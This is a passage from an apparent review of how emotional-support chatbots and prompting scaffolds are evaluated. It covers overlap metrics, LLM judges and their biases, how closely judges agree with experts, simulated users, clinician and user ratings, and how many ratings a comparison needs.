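BLEU comes from machine translation and ROUGE from summarisation, where two good translations or summaries of the same text should share much of their wording. Gu and colleagues give the formulas that studies of emotional support now use for both metrics.

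Let c be the number of words in the model's reply and r the number in the reference reply. Let p₁ be the share of words in the model's reply that also occur in the reference, and p₂ the same share for pairs of neighbouring words. A repeated word counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference.

BLEU-2 = BP · √(p₁ · p₂)

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the reply (length c) is longer than the reference (length r), and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. Without it, three words copied from the reference would get a perfect score.

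ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has L words, the version that weighs both texts equally is:

ROUGE-L = 2L / (r + c)

In another standard version, only L / r counts, so ROUGE-L scores from different papers aren't always comparable.

Distinct-n measures variety. It is the number of different n-word sequences in a model's replies divided by the total number of n-word sequences. If a model answers two people with "I'm so sorry", its output has four word pairs but only two different ones, so distinct-2 is 0.5. Papers usually multiply all these scores by 100.

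Distinct-n ignores both the reference reply and the conversation, so random words would score close to 100. Gu and colleagues tried eight ways of prompting Llama 3 8B on EmpatheticDialogues. Prompting the model to write an outline first gave the highest distinct-2 (48.59) and the lowest BLEU-2 (1.79).

### A poor reply that wins

Suppose a crowdworker answered the bereaved user with "I'm so sorry for your loss. Have you told your brother how you feel?" This 14-word reply is the reference. Two models then reply to the same message.

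- **Reply A:** "I'm sorry for your loss. Your brother is right, so let him clear the flat."
- **Reply B:** "Nobody gets to decide how you should be coping after three weeks. What makes the door so hard?"

Reply A takes the brother's side and tells the user to give in. Reply B responds to the pressure to cope and asks about the door. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, and counting "I'm" as one word, the scores are:

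| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Words shared with the reference | 8 of 15 | 3 of 18 |
| Word pairs shared with the reference | 4 of 14 | 1 of 17 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 1 |
| BLEU-2 | √(8/15 × 4/14) = 0.390 | √(3/18 × 1/17) = 0.099 |
| ROUGE-L | 2 × 7 / 29 = 0.483 | 2 × 2 / 32 = 0.125 |

Reply A scores about four times as high as the other reply on both metrics. The four word pairs it shares with the reference are "sorry for", "for your", "your loss" and "your brother", and the first three come from a stock condolence. It also gets credit for matching "so", although the word means "therefore" in the reply and "very" in the reference.

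### One reference for many good replies

A single reference reply is one person's choice among many good replies. If the crowdworker had asked about the door instead, reply B would have scored much higher.

Researchers have known about this problem for a decade. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) compared metrics with human judgements of replies on Twitter and in a technical support forum. BLEU-4, which also counts sequences of three and four words, correlated very weakly with the judgements, if at all. On the technical support data, no metric correlated significantly with the judgements. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) scored replies against several human-written references instead of one, and every metric matched human judgements more closely. ESConv, however, has only one reference for each turn,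 the reply the supporter sent.

Adding more reference replies wouldn't solve the problem of their quality. In Gu and colleagues' study, interns rated the datasets' human replies slightly below those from plain GPT-4o. Once a model writes better replies than the crowdworkers did, a difference between its replies and theirs no longer indicates a fault.

Extra length also lowers overlap scores. Messages in ESConv average about 19 words. If a 100-word reply contained a 20-word reference in full, its BLEU-2 score could still be only √(20/100 × 19/99), or 0.196, because the other 80 words would count against it regardless of their content. Scaffolds often make replies longer. Qian and colleagues' two-stage method, for instance, doubled the length of its example. Scaffolds also tend to add details from the user's own message, such as the Saturday deadline, which a generic reference may not mention.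 Both changes can improve a reply for the user while lowering its BLEU-2 score.

A rise in overlap can be just as misleading. CoCT's prompt lists ESConv's support strategies, which could make a model write more like ESConv's supporters, whether or not its replies help more.

Many of the differences are also small. When Gu and colleagues changed only the punctuation mark around CoCT's labels, Llama 3 8B's BLEU-2 score on ESConv varied from 4.38 to 4.86. That 0.48-point range is wider than the 0.31-point gap between the plain model and the same model with ECoT, so a prompt detail as minor as punctuation could account for the gap.

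### How an LLM judge produces a score

An LLM judge reads the conversation, one or two replies and a rubric, then gives a score or picks the better reply. It needs no reference reply, and a capable judge would have little trouble seeing that reply A is worse.

LLM judges differ in how they turn a rubric into a score. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes an influential design called G-EVAL. The judge first writes out the steps for applying each criterion, then fills in a form. The final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If it gives a 4 a probability of 0.6 and a 5 a probability of 0.4, the reply scores 4.4. This captures small differences that whole numbers would hide, but it can't correct a judge that assesses the wrong qualities.

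### Length, stock empathy and familiar style

A long reply can score higher than a short one because it has room to meet more of the rubric's criteria. If the rubric lists warmth, understanding, exploration and useful suggestions, a reply with two sentences for each will score better than a single good question, even though a struggling user may have energy only for the question.

Some tests directly reward length. Gu and colleagues used a benchmark of everyday chat whose measures are the average length of replies and the number of exchanges. CoCT's replies averaged 67.0 in length and plain replies 46.4, which counts as an improvement whether or not people wanted longer replies.

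Visible expressions of empathy raise scores for a similar reason. EPITOME, a widely used set of questions about empathy, includes one on whether a reply expresses or alludes to "warmth, compassion, concern, or similar feelings". The sentence "I'm so sorry you're going through this, and your feelings are completely valid" meets that test whether the user has been bereaved, failed an exam or received a parking fine. A scaffold that instructs the model to name the emotion and show empathy will produce more sentences like this, so its replies will meet the criterion whether or not the model has understood the situation. ECoT's guidelines and its judge's criteria overlapped in this way.

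People can tire of such sentences. In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), eight experienced counsellors played difficult clients in conversations with Chinese support chatbots. Afterwards they complained of repetitive validation, template-like wording and too much agreement with the client.

LLM judges also tend to favour writing like their own. Genovese and colleagues report that G-EVAL, running on GPT-4, scored summaries by GPT-3.5 above human-written ones even when human annotators preferred the latter. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) discusses several explanations. The model's own text may be better, though some bias remains after researchers account for quality. The text may be more familiar to the model. Or the model may favour a certain style both when writing and when judging.

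Their own experiments tested a different bias, a model's preference for its own name. They asked GPT-4o to match positive and negative words with its own name or a rival's. It showed no significant preference when it had no information about which model it was. When told it was ChatGPT, it favoured ChatGPT in more than 90% of its answers, and when told it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini in nearly all of them. Researchers can remove this bias by hiding which model wrote each reply, but the judge can still see the reply's style.

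In a test of a scaffold, the plain and scaffolded replies usually come from the same model, so a judge's bias towards that model's style should raise both scores about equally, unless the scaffold strengthens that style. Self-refinement may do this, because each rewrite moves the text further towards what the model would score highly.

### How far judges agree with experts

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025) is the most careful test of LLM judges on supportive replies. It used 50 conversations from each of four datasets, including EmpatheticDialogues. Three communication experts, all co-authors of the paper, and three language models answered the same 21 questions about the replies. The main results come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also received a written description of empathic communication and three expert-scored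 examples.

The study measured agreement with weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O_ij / Σ (i − j)² E_ij

O_ij is the share of cases in which one rater gave score i and the other gave j. E_ij is the share we would expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. Squaring the difference between the two scores makes a two-point disagreement count four times as much as a one-point disagreement. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

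Across the 21 questions, median agreement was 0.60 between the judge and the experts, and 0.58 between pairs of experts. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) described this as judging "almost as well as human experts". Kumar and colleagues compared the judge with the median of the three experts' scores, which is steadier than any single expert's, so its slightly higher figure doesn't show that it judges better than an expert.

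The results for individual questions are more useful to anyone testing a scaffold.

| What the question asks about the reply | Experts with one another | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Gives practical advice or help | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gives unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Validates the person's emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Would make the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 |
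| Shows understanding of the person's feelings | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 |

The judge did well on behaviour that is visible in the text, such as asking a question or giving advice. This gives some support to Huang and colleagues' use of judges to measure advice restraint, although their judges differed in how severely they scored it.

The judge did much worse on the general question about understanding feelings, the one closest to the single "empathy" score in many studies of scaffolds. Its weakest result was on dismissive replies, such as telling someone that everybody wishes things were different. Kappa can be low because one score is much more common than the others, but the experts reached a kappa of 0.49 on the same conversations. A judge this weak could fail to detect that a scaffold made replies colder.

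People wrote the supportive replies in all four collections, so the study couldn't detect a preference for model-written text. Experts are also an imperfect standard, since their ratings agreed only weakly (0.11) with how recipients said the support made them feel.

Gains reported on many criteria at once may not be separate improvements. One of the collections has nine questions, on qualities such as feeling understood, validated, accepted and cared for. For eight of them, the experts' answers to the other questions predicted more than 90% of the variation (a variance inflation factor above 10). A scaffold that scores higher on all nine may therefore have improved only one or two distinct qualities.

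Agreement was lower for whole counselling sessions. *Understanding the Therapeutic Relationship between Counselors and Clients in Online Text-based Counseling* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024) examines the working alliance, or how far counsellor and client agree on goals and methods and how strong their bond is. Three trained experts rated 79 sessions on 12 questions, and several language models rated the same sessions.

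| Instructions to GPT-4 | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| The questions alone | 0.39 |
| General scoring guidelines | 0.39 |
| Detailed guidelines for each question and score | 0.50 |
| Detailed guidelines, citing evidence before scoring | 0.50 |

The last row shows the best result for any model, 0.502 before rounding. Nearly all of GPT-4's improvement came from telling it exactly what each score means, and the reasoning step added only 0.006. Many of the replies in earlier sections also benefited more from guidance than from extra reasoning.

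A correlation of 0.50 means that the judge's scores account for a quarter of the variation in the experts' scores. Correlation also doesn't show whether a judge scores too high overall, because a judge that rated every session exactly one point above the experts would correlate perfectly with them. The estimate is rough because the 79 sessions involved only eight clients and four counsellors.

An LLM judge that gives the same rating three times is consistent, but it may still disagree with experts. Another model, GLM-4, gave almost identical ratings each time it scored a session (a consistency of 0.99, where 1 is perfect), but its best correlation with the experts was 0.47.

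The pattern also appears in medical question answering. Genovese and colleagues describe a test in which five open models judged answers to patients' questions. On average, the models matched the clinicians' label 99% of the time for grammar and 98% for agreement with scientific consensus, but only 49% for empathy. The scales had two or three labels, so 49% is at best a little better than guessing. The high figures also call for some caution, because most answers had the same label on those criteria.

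### What a correlation of 0.4 predicts

Suppose a scaffold raises a judge's average score by one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. If judge and human scores have a correlation of ρ, the best straight-line forecast of the human gain, in standard deviations, is:

human gain = ρ × judge gain

Huang and colleagues' judges correlated at about 0.40 with ESConv participants' ratings of their own conversations. At that correlation, a rise of one standard deviation in the judge's score predicts a rise of 0.4 standard deviations in the human rating. That is about a third of a point if human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 on a five-point scale. A judge gain of 0.2 standard deviations would then predict a human gain of about 0.06 points, which a small panel of raters couldn't detect.

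Even this forecast assumes that scaffolded replies differ from plain ones in the same ways that high-scoring replies differ from low-scoring ones, which may not be true. If a scaffold adds only length and stock sympathy, the judge's score can rise by a full standard deviation while people see no improvement, or even like the replies less. GPT-3.5's essay scores diverged from human scores in this way during self-refinement. The forecast could also be too low if a scaffold changes something that people value but that barely affects the judge's score.

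When judge and people use the same scale, we can write the problem exactly. Let ΔJ be the change in the judge's average score, ΔH the change in the human average, and ΔE the change in the judge's average error:

ΔJ = ΔH + ΔE

Random errors largely cancel out over a thousand replies, so even a judge that correlates only modestly with human ratings can measure an average difference well, provided its average error is the same for plain and scaffolded replies. If it overrates plain replies by 0.3 points and scaffolded ones by 0.7, its scores will show a gain of 0.4 even if the two kinds are equally good. To check for this, researchers need human ratings of a sample of each kind. Many studies validate their judge on one mixed set of replies, or not at all, so their results don't show whether its error differs between the two.

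Correlations also shrink when the replies are similar in quality. If a judge's scores vary u times as much in a new set of replies as in the set used to validate it, the correlation usually changes to about:

ρ′ = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

When the variation is halved, a correlation of ρ = 0.5 falls to ρ′ = 0.28. A judge that can tell a weak chatbot from a strong one may therefore be much less useful for comparing two versions of GPT-4o, which is the comparison needed to test a scaffold.

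### Simulated users who are easy to help

Many of the tests in earlier sections also used a language model in place of the user. Yang and colleagues argue that these simulated users are too cooperative. They explain their problem clearly, answer questions, accept a new way of seeing things and feel better within a few turns.

The counsellors' difficult clients gave short or vague answers, rejected help, avoided the main issue, had unstable emotions or saw everything in absolute terms. Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 to build a simulator that reproduces much of this behaviour. It controls how much the simulated user engages, resists and discloses, and a separate part updates the user's emotion on each turn. They tested 17 systems on 50 cases, once with this simulator and once with an ordinary one given only the person's profile and situation. Qwen3-Max scored every conversation from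 1 to 5.

| System | Empathy: ordinary user | Empathy: difficult user | Engagement: ordinary user | Engagement: difficult user | Mood improvement: ordinary user | Mood improvement: difficult user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.00 | 3.12 | 4.94 | 1.82 | 4.88 | 1.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.00 | 2.76 | 5.00 | 1.70 | 4.98 | 1.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.00 | 2.28 | 4.90 | 1.36 | 4.76 | 1.10 |
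| GPT-4o | 4.28 | 2.06 | 3.60 | 1.20 | 3.42 | 1.08 |
| SoulChat2.0, a specialised support model | 4.44 | 2.04 | 3.66 | 1.12 | 3.24 | 1.02 |

GPT-5.4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.2 all got the maximum score for empathy with ordinary users, but they were up to 0.84 points apart with difficult users. A researcher who tested only ordinary users might have concluded that the three were equally good, and no scaffold could have raised their scores.

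Testing with a cooperative user may favour scaffolds that explore before they advise, because such a user gives every question a useful answer. It doesn't automatically favour scaffolds over direct prompting, since both are tested with the same kind of user. In one of the difficult conversations, a man caught between his mother and his wife said GPT-5.4's opening question didn't help him. GPT-5.4 agreed and suggested words he could say to each of them. A pipeline with a compulsory exploration stage would have produced another question. In a similar conversation, GPT-4o kept recommending that the man listen to both sides, even after he had said this didn't help.

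The low scores don't measure how real people would react, because on each turn the simulator has a 30% chance of making the user more negative, frustrated or resistant than before. It is instructed to find a cause in the last reply, but the timing is random. For SoulChat2.0, this emotional instability alone cut mood improvement from 3.24 to 1.10, whereas limited disclosure alone cut it only to 2.92. The model playing the user also mattered. SoulChat2.0's empathy score with difficult users was 2.62 when GPT-4o played them and 1.68 when Qwen3-8B did. Real users probably fall somewhere between the easy and difficult simulated users, so a scaffold that helps with both is a safer choice than one that helps only with the easy ones.

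Yang and colleagues found that the judge and the counsellors ranked eight systems similarly for avoiding repetition (rank correlation 0.76), but agreed much less on empathy (0.28) and mood improvement (0.09). The judge had given almost every system a very low score for mood, so there was little difference to rank. These correlations are rough, since they come from only eight systems with three counsellors for each, but they fit Kumar and colleagues' finding that judges do best on what is visible in the text. They also suggest that a rubric can counteract the advantage of longer replies if it counts repetition as a fault.

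### Clear failures and explicit criteria

Automatic judging works better when a reply can be plainly wrong and the rubric describes how. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) used it in *Between Help and Harm* to check how five models respond to people in crisis. Psychologists, practitioners and people with lived experience of mental illness helped write separate criteria for six kinds of crisis, including suicidal thoughts, self-harm and violent thoughts. The judge received the user's message, the type of crisis, the reply and the criteria for that type, and scored the reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

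Two people and three candidate judges first scored the same sample of replies. GPT-4o mini came closest to the people, scoring within one point of them 84% of the time, compared with 95% between the two people. Its average error was 0.65 points, compared with a difference of 0.46 between the people. "Within one point" is lenient on a five-point scale, since it counts a 2 and a 3 as agreement. But GPT-4o mini scored too generously 23.5% of the time and too strictly 20.7% of the time, so it had no strong general bias.

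Testing the judges before choosing one mattered. Llama 4 Scout scored replies too high 34.7% of the time and too low only 7.1%, so it would have made every system look safer. Averaging the three judges didn't help, as the average was within one point of the human scores only 77% of the time. However, Genovese and colleagues describe a study in which a panel of smaller judges from different model families beat a single large one at marking answers to factual questions and at ranking chatbots. A panel can cancel out errors that differ between judges, but not errors they share.

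GPT-4o mini was both the judge and one of the five models tested, so its scores could have favored its own replies. Yet it rated its own replies harmful markedly more often than GPT-5 nano's. Explicit criteria may not remove this kind of bias, but here they were enough to reveal a large difference in safety.

It would have been impractical to check about 30,000 replies with human raters alone. Developers could use the same method to compare a scaffold with direct prompting and look for cases where the extra steps removed a referral or a question about safety. Simpler checks can count words, questions or unrequested suggestions without a judge.

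Scoring is less reliable when a message's danger isn't obvious. GPT-4o mini also had to classify the type of crisis in each message, which determined the criteria for scoring the reply. It answered "no crisis" for 42% of the messages that a human expert had labelled an anxiety crisis, and other experts did the same about half the time. If it labels "I just want to be with her" as ordinary grief, the judge won't receive the criteria for suicidal thoughts and could give a warm reply full marks.

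## What human raters measure and how far they agree

Researchers usually check automatic scores against human ratings, but raters differ widely in what they know about a conversation, such as the one in which the reply asks the bereaved user what makes the door of their mother's flat so hard to open.

| Rater | What they can judge from | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker | The transcript and a short question about it | How the user felt, and often what the researchers mean by "empathy" |
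| Trained annotator | The transcript, with definitions and practice examples | How the user felt and what they were hoping for |
| Clinician | The transcript, with professional knowledge of risk and treatment | The user's history and what happened afterwards |
| The person who had the conversation | Their own mood, hopes and history | Risks they don't recognise in themselves |

Kumar and colleagues asked crowd workers the same questions about supportive conversations that they had asked communication experts. Crowd workers agreed with the experts much less than the experts agreed with one another, though the paper gives the figure for crowd workers as 0.33 in one place and 0.20 in another. Averaging the crowd workers' answers didn't close this gap. Crowd workers also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. One of four crowd workers agreed with the experts that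 "we all wish things were different" was dismissive, but the other three thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more or showed understanding.

The experts' scores matched recipients' own ratings poorly, though, and the crowd workers' scores came closer on most of the qualities (0.33 against 0.11). Kumar and colleagues warn that recipients and crowd workers may both have rated generously, which would make their scores similar even if they judged the replies differently. Lay raters may therefore predict reasonably well whether people will like a reply, but they are poor at spotting dismissive replies.

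### Users who rate their own conversations

In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from the people who had the conversations. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company talked to a chatbot whenever they wanted help. Afterwards they rated each reply from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) for empathy overall and on seven dimensions, such as understanding their feelings and responding appropriately. They then rated the whole conversation. The 695 conversations averaged ten turns. About 30% concerned personal issues, and the rest were about work problems or tasks such as writing.

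Conversations with at least one reply that the user rated poor or very poor scored 0.66 points lower on overall empathy, a large difference of 1.14 standard deviations, after adjusting for the model, the topic and the user's characteristics. The poor reply may not have caused all of this difference, because the same person gave both ratings, and someone already annoyed with the chatbot would probably mark both down. These conversations were also longer (11.7 turns compared with 9.5), perhaps because users kept trying to get what they wanted.

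Even so, the result is a problem for studies that rate one reply at a time, as many tests of scaffolds do. Suppose each reply has a 10% chance of being poor, independently of the others. The chance that a ten-turn conversation contains at least one poor reply is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A scaffold that halved the rate of poor replies would reduce this to 40%. But in a test of 30 single replies, the expected number of poor ones would fall only from 3 to 1.5, a difference raters could easily miss. A scaffold could also improve the typical reply but occasionally produce a bad one, so that it scored better on single replies but spoiled more conversations.

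Users often gave low marks for advice that came too early. One user worried about several projects got seven suggestions and said the list was overwhelming. When the chatbot apologised and offered three more, the user rated that reply poor and commented that they would feel "invalidated" if a person had spoken to them that way. Another user, upset about their boss, rated a reply very poor for "jumping to solutions right away".

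Some complaints would have been impossible to predict from the transcript. One user marked the chatbot down for not providing videos, but had never asked for any. This helps explain why GPT-4o's predictions correlated only modestly (0.37) with users' empathy ratings, even though it was given the full conversation and definitions of all seven dimensions. It chose exactly the right level 48.7% of the time, while always answering "very good" would have been right about 47% of the time. Suh and colleagues found no significant effect of reply length on users' ratings, whereas LLM judges can be biased towards long replies.

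The study also compared four versions of the chatbot. GPT-4 scored 0.35 points higher when its prompt described the seven dimensions, so again, telling the model what a good reply looks like was enough to improve it. A GPT-3.5 version that extracted the user's intentions before each reply did not differ significantly from plain GPT-4 or Llama 2. The study didn't test plain GPT-3.5, so we can't tell whether the extra stage helped. These models are old, and technology workers are more used to chatbots than most people.

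### Why clinicians disagree

Clinicians can recognise risks that users and lay raters miss, but they often disagree about what makes a reply good. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about mental health. After practising together for 90 minutes, they scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

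The researchers measured agreement between the psychiatrists with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the replies. The overall ICC was 0.27, so the other 73% of the variation came from differences between the psychiatrists and from error. For individual factors, the ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly a reply states the chatbot's limits) to 0.295 for active listening, and was 0.204 for empathy. The psychiatrists disagreed much more about replies on suicidal thoughts and hallucinations than about those on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

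Interviews suggested the raters were applying different standards rather than making mistakes. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and gave the highest ratings on average. Another also considered whether a cold but safe reply would make the person close the chat. The strictest gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few did, so this psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 for boundaries.

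Low agreement of this kind doesn't always ruin a test of a scaffold. If one psychiatrist scores everything a point lower than another, and both rate the plain and scaffolded replies, the difference in severity cancels out. But it matters if they disagree about which reply is better. A scaffold that added "I'm an AI, not a professional" would please the strictest psychiatrist and might do nothing for the other two, and averaging their scores would hide that disagreement. If different psychiatrists rated the two versions, differences in their severity would also look like an effect of the scaffold.

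All three also pointed to effects that no clinician can see in a single reply. A reassuring reply may feel supportive today but delay treatment for years, and the same words may help one person and harm another. One of the three added that there is no objective test for a good response.

In other studies, agreement ranged from weak to good. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians rated how concerning chatbots' behaviour was in simulated conversations. Their ICC was 0.31, and an LLM judge's ratings correlated better with a clinician's (0.49) than two clinicians' ratings did with each other (0.41). In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots with simulated teenagers, clinicians reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.55 after two calibration sessions. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement.

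The most encouraging result comes from a validation of VERA-MH, a safety test that uses simulated users at risk of suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations on five questions, and their overall agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports earlier trials in which pairs of clinicians gave the same rating only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the question. In those trials, the automatic judge gave the top rating, "best practice", in 88% of cases, compared with the clinicians' 46%.

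A rubric with a few clearly named levels of harm probably helped the clinicians agree. The conversations also varied widely in quality, with 31% of the ratings at "best practice" and 24% at "high potential for harm", and large differences are easier to agree on. Plain and scaffolded versions of a strong chatbot may differ too little for clinicians to agree this well.

### OpenAI's clinician review

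In October 2025, OpenAI published one of the largest clinician reviews of a chatbot's replies in sensitive conversations. Psychiatrists and psychologists judged more than 1,800 replies to compare an updated GPT-5 with older models. OpenAI had updated the model through further training rather than a prompting scaffold, but the review still shows how hard it is to compare human and automatic results.

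The clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, but this figure is not corrected for chance. If two clinicians each called half of the replies undesirable at random, they would agree 50% of the time. Agreement of 74%, the midpoint of the range, would then be (0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.48 after correction. If each called only a fifth undesirable, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and the corrected figure would be 0.19. OpenAI describes the agreement as fair but doesn't report how often clinicians gave each answer, so we can't make the correction.

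The company also ran automated tests of whether replies complied with its guidelines. The last column below shows the reduction in non-compliant replies, calculated from those results.

| Topic | Clinicians: fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o | Automated test: compliant replies, earlier GPT-5 to updated GPT-5 | Automated test: fall in non-compliant replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 27% to 92% | 89% |
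| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% to 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 50% to 97% | 94% |

In mental health conversations, clinicians found less than half the improvement that the automated test did, but the two used different baselines. The clinicians compared the updated model with GPT-4o, while the automated test compared it with the GPT-5 of August 2025. If GPT-4o handled these conversations better than that earlier GPT-5, the clinicians would have found a smaller improvement even if the automated test was perfectly accurate. To find out how much of an automated gain clinicians would also see, OpenAI would have to have clinicians and the automated test score the same replies from the same two models.

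The company's headline figure of 65–80% is a separate estimate, partly from real ChatGPT traffic.

Both tests used conversations chosen to be difficult, so their failure rates don't apply to everyday use. OpenAI had little alternative, because these conversations are rare. It estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The shares of messages are 0.05% for suicidal thoughts or intent, 0.03% for attachment and 0.01% for psychosis or mania. A random sample of 10,000 messages would therefore contain only about five with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so testing a scaffold only on ordinary messages could fail to detect that it makes crisis replies worse.

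### Eight experts and 490 replies

A reply can score well on one quality and poorly on another, so a good score can obscure a weakness. For *A Multistage Fine-Tuning and Empathy Alignment Approach*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a separate team from the one at Tencent, took 70 moments from real counselling sessions in China. They collected seven replies to each, six from language models plus the counsellor's original reply. Eight clinical experts rated all 490 replies from 0 (poor) to 2 (good) without knowing where they came from.

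| Source of the reply | Attunement to the person's feelings | Choice of support strategy | Helpfulness | Safety and professional boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterGLM | 1.52 | 1.44 | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| YuanChat-Huozi3.5 | 1.28 | 1.39 | 1.26 | 1.69 |
| Counsellor | 1.13 | 1.31 | 1.22 | 1.69 |
| YuanChat-GLM4-9B | 1.03 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.52 |
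| Huozi3.5 | 0.33 | 1.07 | 1.23 | 1.45 |

GPT-4 matched the counsellors on helpfulness but scored far below them on attunement. The researchers trained their own YuanChat models on counselling sessions. Training Huozi3.5 this way raised its attunement by 0.95 points but its helpfulness by only 0.03. Measuring only helpfulness would have shown almost no improvement.

The table doesn't show that CharacterGLM, a model built to play characters, is a better counsellor than a person. Most of the sessions were spoken, so the experts were often comparing transcribed speech with text a model had written to be read. They also judged one reply at a time, while counselling depends on what happens over a whole session. Their agreement was moderate, with an alpha of 0.43 for attunement and 0.49 to 0.55 for the other qualities.

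Wang and colleagues also recruited 50 master's students in clinical and counselling psychology, who agreed with one another much more closely (0.77 for empathy on a similar measure). But raters who agree with one another can still reach a different conclusion from more experienced people. On conversations from the same counselling records, the students rated Huozi3.5 as more empathic than GLM-4-9B-Chat (0.76 against 0.61), while the experts rated it as far less attuned (0.33 against 0.97). The comparison isn't exact, because the two groups saw different samples and answered questions with slightly different wording.

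The study also tested a scaffold called E-URIAL, which predicts the user's emotion and a suitable support strategy, finds similar moments in counselling records, and adds the labels and the counsellors' replies to the prompt. The prompt also includes an instruction to reason step by step. The results below are for GPT-4, scored automatically on how strongly each reply expresses empathy.

| GPT-4 prompt | Automatic empathy score | Human rating: empathy | Human rating: helpfulness |
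|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| E-URIAL, one example | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| E-URIAL, three examples | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| E-URIAL, ten examples | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

With three examples, all the scores rose. With one example, the automatic empathy score rose and people found the replies more helpful, but their empathy rating fell slightly. These differences were reported without confidence intervals or significance tests, so the fall may be due to chance.

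Most of the benefit seems to come from the retrieved examples. On YuanChat-Huozi3.5, the human empathy rating was 0.86 without the scaffold and 0.89 with all of it. The rating dropped to 0.73 when the researchers kept the labels and instructions but replaced the retrieved examples with fixed, generic ones.

### Who is rating and what they wanted

Different groups of people can prefer different replies. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 8,000 English conversations between 21 models and people from 74 countries. Users gave higher scores to well-reasoned, nuanced replies, while compassion made much less difference. People who thought AI should reflect their own values gave less weight to reasoning and more to curiosity, which includes asking follow-up questions. A scaffold that has the model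 ask questions before advising might therefore do better with them. But preferences for compassion and respect were fairly consistent across age, gender and ethnicity. The conversations covered general and controversial topics, so people in distress might value compassion more than these users did.

*Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025), a study of replies to personal dilemmas, also found clear differences between demographic groups. In Suh and colleagues' study, people who often manage their emotions by rethinking a situation wanted relatively less empathy when they brought a personal or work problem. A panel of only students or technology workers may therefore favour a scaffold whose replies other users would find too warm or too analytical.

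People's ratings can also depend on whether they wanted to talk to an AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments. The researchers asked people whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other, told them which, and had them chat for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

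Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it rated their partner's empathy about 0.7 points higher than those who got a human. Among people who had chosen a human, those who got the AI did not rate their partner as significantly more empathic than those who got a human, but they were somewhat more satisfied with the conversation. An LLM judge found no difference in the AI's empathy between people who had chosen it and people who hadn't. This suggests that the difference lay in how people experienced the replies, although an LLM judge can miss subtle differences in tone. People also chose their preferred partner themselves, so those who chose the AI may differ from the others in ways that affect their ratings.

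This finding limits how far the results apply when a test randomly assigns users to a plain or a scaffolded version of the same chatbot. Volunteers for a chatbot study probably include many people who like talking to chatbots, and they may rate the plain version so highly that a scaffold can't raise the ratings much. The finding doesn't bias the comparison between the two versions, because each group should contain a similar mix of people.

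A reply that users rate highly isn't always good for them. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues found that people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI for personal matters afterwards, and those whose chatbot expressed more empathy were less likely to choose a person. These are only correlations, but a clinician worried about emotional reliance might give a reply a lower rating for the same warmth that the user liked.

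### How many ratings a comparison needs

Even with the right raters, a study can be too small to detect a scaffold's effect. If σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and δ the difference to detect, the number of independent ratings needed for each version is about:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

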